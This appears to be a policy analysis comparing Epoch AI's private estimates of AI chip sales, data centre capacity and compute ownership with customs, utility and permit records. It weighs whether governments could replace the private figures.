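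Epoch AI overestimated the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon had received. In January 2026 it was "relatively confident" that the number was more than 2 million, and its central estimate was 2.5 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and published the size of its error.

### From photographs to megawatts

Epoch AI's data centre dataset starts from buildings instead of sales. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then looks for permits and company statements. AI data centres need so much cooling that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, converts this into power for computing equipment, and divides by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips.

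At a Google building in Omaha, the images showed seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 GW. Epoch AI now expects its estimates of computing power capacity in megawatts to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

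According to Epoch AI, the dataset had 99 sites by late November 2026, with 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment and 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. The largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW. The dataset covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so a world total extrapolated from these sites would be very imprecise.

### Commercial estimates

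Market research firms sell more detailed figures. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026) covers shipments, revenue and average prices for GPUs and custom chips. Buyers get a breakdown by product that Epoch AI can only partly reproduce from public evidence, but outsiders can't check how the firm arrived at it.

Private estimates also depend on each other. To estimate the world market for high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI divides a memory maker's revenue by Counterpoint's estimate of that company's market share. If the true share is 50% and Counterpoint estimates 55%, Epoch AI's total will be 9% too low. Two private estimates that match may therefore share the same error.

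Estimates can also disagree because they define a site differently. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, describes a ranking led by Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, which each combine several campuses. SemiAnalysis puts the Columbus cluster above 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch AI generally treats buildings as one site only if they are less than 10 km apart, and it counts only AI chips, so Colossus 2 comes first in its list.

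### The latest totals

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that the chip companies it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. The earlier total of 15 million was lower partly because it left out most of Nvidia's last quarter. For most individual chips, the high end of the 90% range is about twice the low end.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. Quarterly sales have grown at a similar rate since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a faster rate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, but that trend started in 2022 and included the surge of 2023. There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI found it wasn't statistically significant. The slowdown may only reflect a pause before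 Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. Nvidia had recognised no revenue from them by July.

### The American customs figure beside the private one

The United States imported 2.0 million to 4.2 million accelerators in 2025, according to the customs method. Epoch AI has no matching figure for American purchases, but an analyst can approximate one by assuming that half to three-quarters of the 10 million H100-equivalents sold that year went to the United States.

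The table below converts the customs figure to the same unit, H100-equivalents, by counting each chip as about 2.2. This is the average for Nvidia's chips outside China in Epoch AI's sales data for January to October 2025.

| United States, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Customs estimate, accelerators | 2.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Customs estimate, H100-equivalents | 4.4 million | 9.2 million |
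| Private estimate, H100-equivalents | 5.0 million | 7.5 million |

The two methods agree well on computing power but not on the number of chips. Companies sold about 5.9 million accelerators worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, excluding Huawei's chips and Nvidia's China-only H20 and using the corrected figures for Amazon. Half to three-quarters of that is 3.0 million to 4.4 million, so the private count for nine months is already higher than the customs count for twelve months.

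Google's TPUs explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's sales data include about 2.1 million of them in those nine months, at a total cost of $8.9 billion. The customs formula assumes $35,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, so it would count $8.9 billion of imports as 180,000 to 255,000 chips. Even if the finished machines cost twice as much as the TPUs inside them, the formula would give at most about 510,000. It also undercounts Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which cost roughly $4,000 each.

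The assumed price suits Nvidia's chips but not the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Customs officials could correct for this, because import entries name the importer and the manufacturer. Outsiders could at least estimate TPU and Trainium imports, subtract them from the total, and convert them separately.

Cheap chips should make the customs figure too low in computing power as well, because a dollar spent on Google's 2025 TPUs buys over three times as many H100-equivalents as a dollar spent on B200s. Servers assembled in American factories lower it further. The ranges still agree, so something else probably raises the customs figure, such as ordinary servers that the assumed AI share does not exclude. The private figure could also be wrong, because the American share is a guess.

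Figures for 2024 suggest that three-quarters is too high a share. American imports under 8471.50 and 8471.80 came to $73 billion that year, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia may avoid recent tariffs on its AI servers*, a figure worth confirming in the Census Bureau's database. Epoch AI's table implies that buyers worldwide spent about $89 billion on accelerators, again without Huawei's chips and the H20. One estimate puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at 38% more than the GPUs alone. If that premium applied to every chip:

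$89 billion × 0.75 × 1.38 ≈ $92 billion

$89 billion × 0.50 × 1.38 ≈ $61 billion

The first result is more than the total value of the imports. The second leaves only $12 billion for all the ordinary servers and other devices under the two codes. Either less than half of the spending was on chips for the United States, or many chips arrived under other codes, such as 8473.30 for parts, or importers declared less than the final buyers paid. Adding imports under 8473.30 would be an easy test of the second explanation.

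World trade totals are much less useful for this comparison. The Federal Reserve economists' total of $272 billion for the first half of 2025 is more than three times the roughly $84 billion buyers spent on accelerators in those months. Waugh's customs measure is also too broad, since computing hardware makes up only about half of it, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026).

### Which private figures could governments replace?

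Government records can currently only supplement private estimates of world sales, because no customs service or licensing office sees every sale. The US government could come close to a full count by requiring Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to report the number of chips by model each quarter. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon already publishes unit figures in its annual report, and Epoch AI used them to work out that it sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025. Even with a count of American designs, a world total would still need private estimates for the rest of China's production.

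Governments have the biggest advantage in measuring the stock of compute by country. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites Epoch AI was then tracking were in China, a count limited by what researchers could verify from open sources. A country that imports all its accelerators could replace private estimates with its own count if importers declared the number of chips in each machine and customs recorded chips leaving the country. The United States would also need reports on chips made domestically.

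Ownership is harder to compare. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that Epoch AI divides up the chips using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Officials could check each owner's stock of chips against import entries and sellers' invoices, but confidentiality rules would stop them from publishing a table of named companies. To replace the private figures, a government would need a law requiring large owners to disclose their chips.

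Utility meters are better than satellite images for measuring operating power. Average use at the sites in Epoch AI's dataset is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so the 20.4 GW of capacity would use between 107 and 143 TWh a year. Meters would give the actual figure. EIA's proposed survey could replace private estimates of the American total if it is compulsory and separates out AI servers, but it wouldn't replace estimates for individual sites.

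Government queues of planned capacity contain far more projects than developers will build. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, which limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years. It also checks progress with satellite images, which showed that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site had paused in January 2025. The original permit could not have shown this. Grid records should supplement this work for now. If grid operators published completion rates by stage, researchers could also use them to check longer forecasts.

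Private researchers have the least evidence about **actual use**. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five leading developers. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from reported power capacity, assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match Nvidia's sales mix. That assumption matters because OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Cloud providers' billing records could replace such estimates for rented chips, but only if a new rule required providers to report chip-hours. Companies that use their own chips would have to report separately.

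### Each side uses the other's data

The Federal Reserve economists took their computing capacity figures from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters. De Soyres and colleagues note that the database covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and they treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Their comparison between countries therefore partly reflects where Epoch AI could find information. The database was last updated in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a central bank cannot control whether updates continue.

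Epoch AI depends on governments too. Its researchers use air permits, a tax agreement for a Texas data centre, lists of new electricity customers from a grid operator, and free images from the European Union's satellites. Its smuggling estimate relies partly on customs data and prosecutions. Its chip model starts from revenue figures that are public because securities law requires listed companies to report them. Where local governments don't publish permits, Epoch AI can't forecast as far ahead.

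### The case for and against an official replacement

The best argument for an official count is that officials can obtain information companies keep private. Epoch AI spent months inferring the number of Trainium2 chips from photographs, wafer forecasts and revenue growth, and was wrong by a factor of 1.8. An official with the power to demand Amazon's inventory could have had the answer much sooner. The same official could also ask which chips are switched on. Even Amazon's disclosure left this unclear, because it described the chips as "landed", which could mean either delivered or working.

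Private researchers can name a data center such as Colossus 2, publish an estimate of its power and explain their reasoning, while a statistical agency with exact figures might have to suppress a whole state's total to protect one company. Local planners and journalists often need the site-level estimate more than an accurate national total.

Government data can arrive sooner or later than private estimates. Customs totals appear within about two months, while Epoch AI's growth estimate for mid-2026 came out on 29 October. EIA's annual survey would be much slower. Private groups can also change their methods within weeks when a company discloses something new, whereas a federal agency usually has to propose changes to a form and wait for comments.

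Adding a number to import declarations would cost a government much less than running a new survey of data centres. Epoch AI's data are free to reuse with attribution, so a government that only needs a rough world total has little reason to pay to collect its own.

Government and private estimates can both be biased by the interests of those who produce them. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production of AI chips at 200,000, while Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, but an administration defending its export controls also has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, but it offers custom research and advisory services and advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it. It publishes its code and sources, which makes bias easier to detect, but its estimates can still be wrong if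 they rely on a company's misleading statement.

Official statistics should be easier to continue than private ones, because an agency can keep the same definitions for decades and require companies to keep answering. But the Berkeley laboratory's electricity estimate still stops at 2023, and staff cuts have weakened the statistical agencies. A private series can end even more suddenly if a funder leaves or a company stops disclosing a figure. Governments should therefore run any new count alongside the private ones for several years. The overlap would show how much of a change in the series came from the new method, and outsiders could still check the official number against the private estimates.
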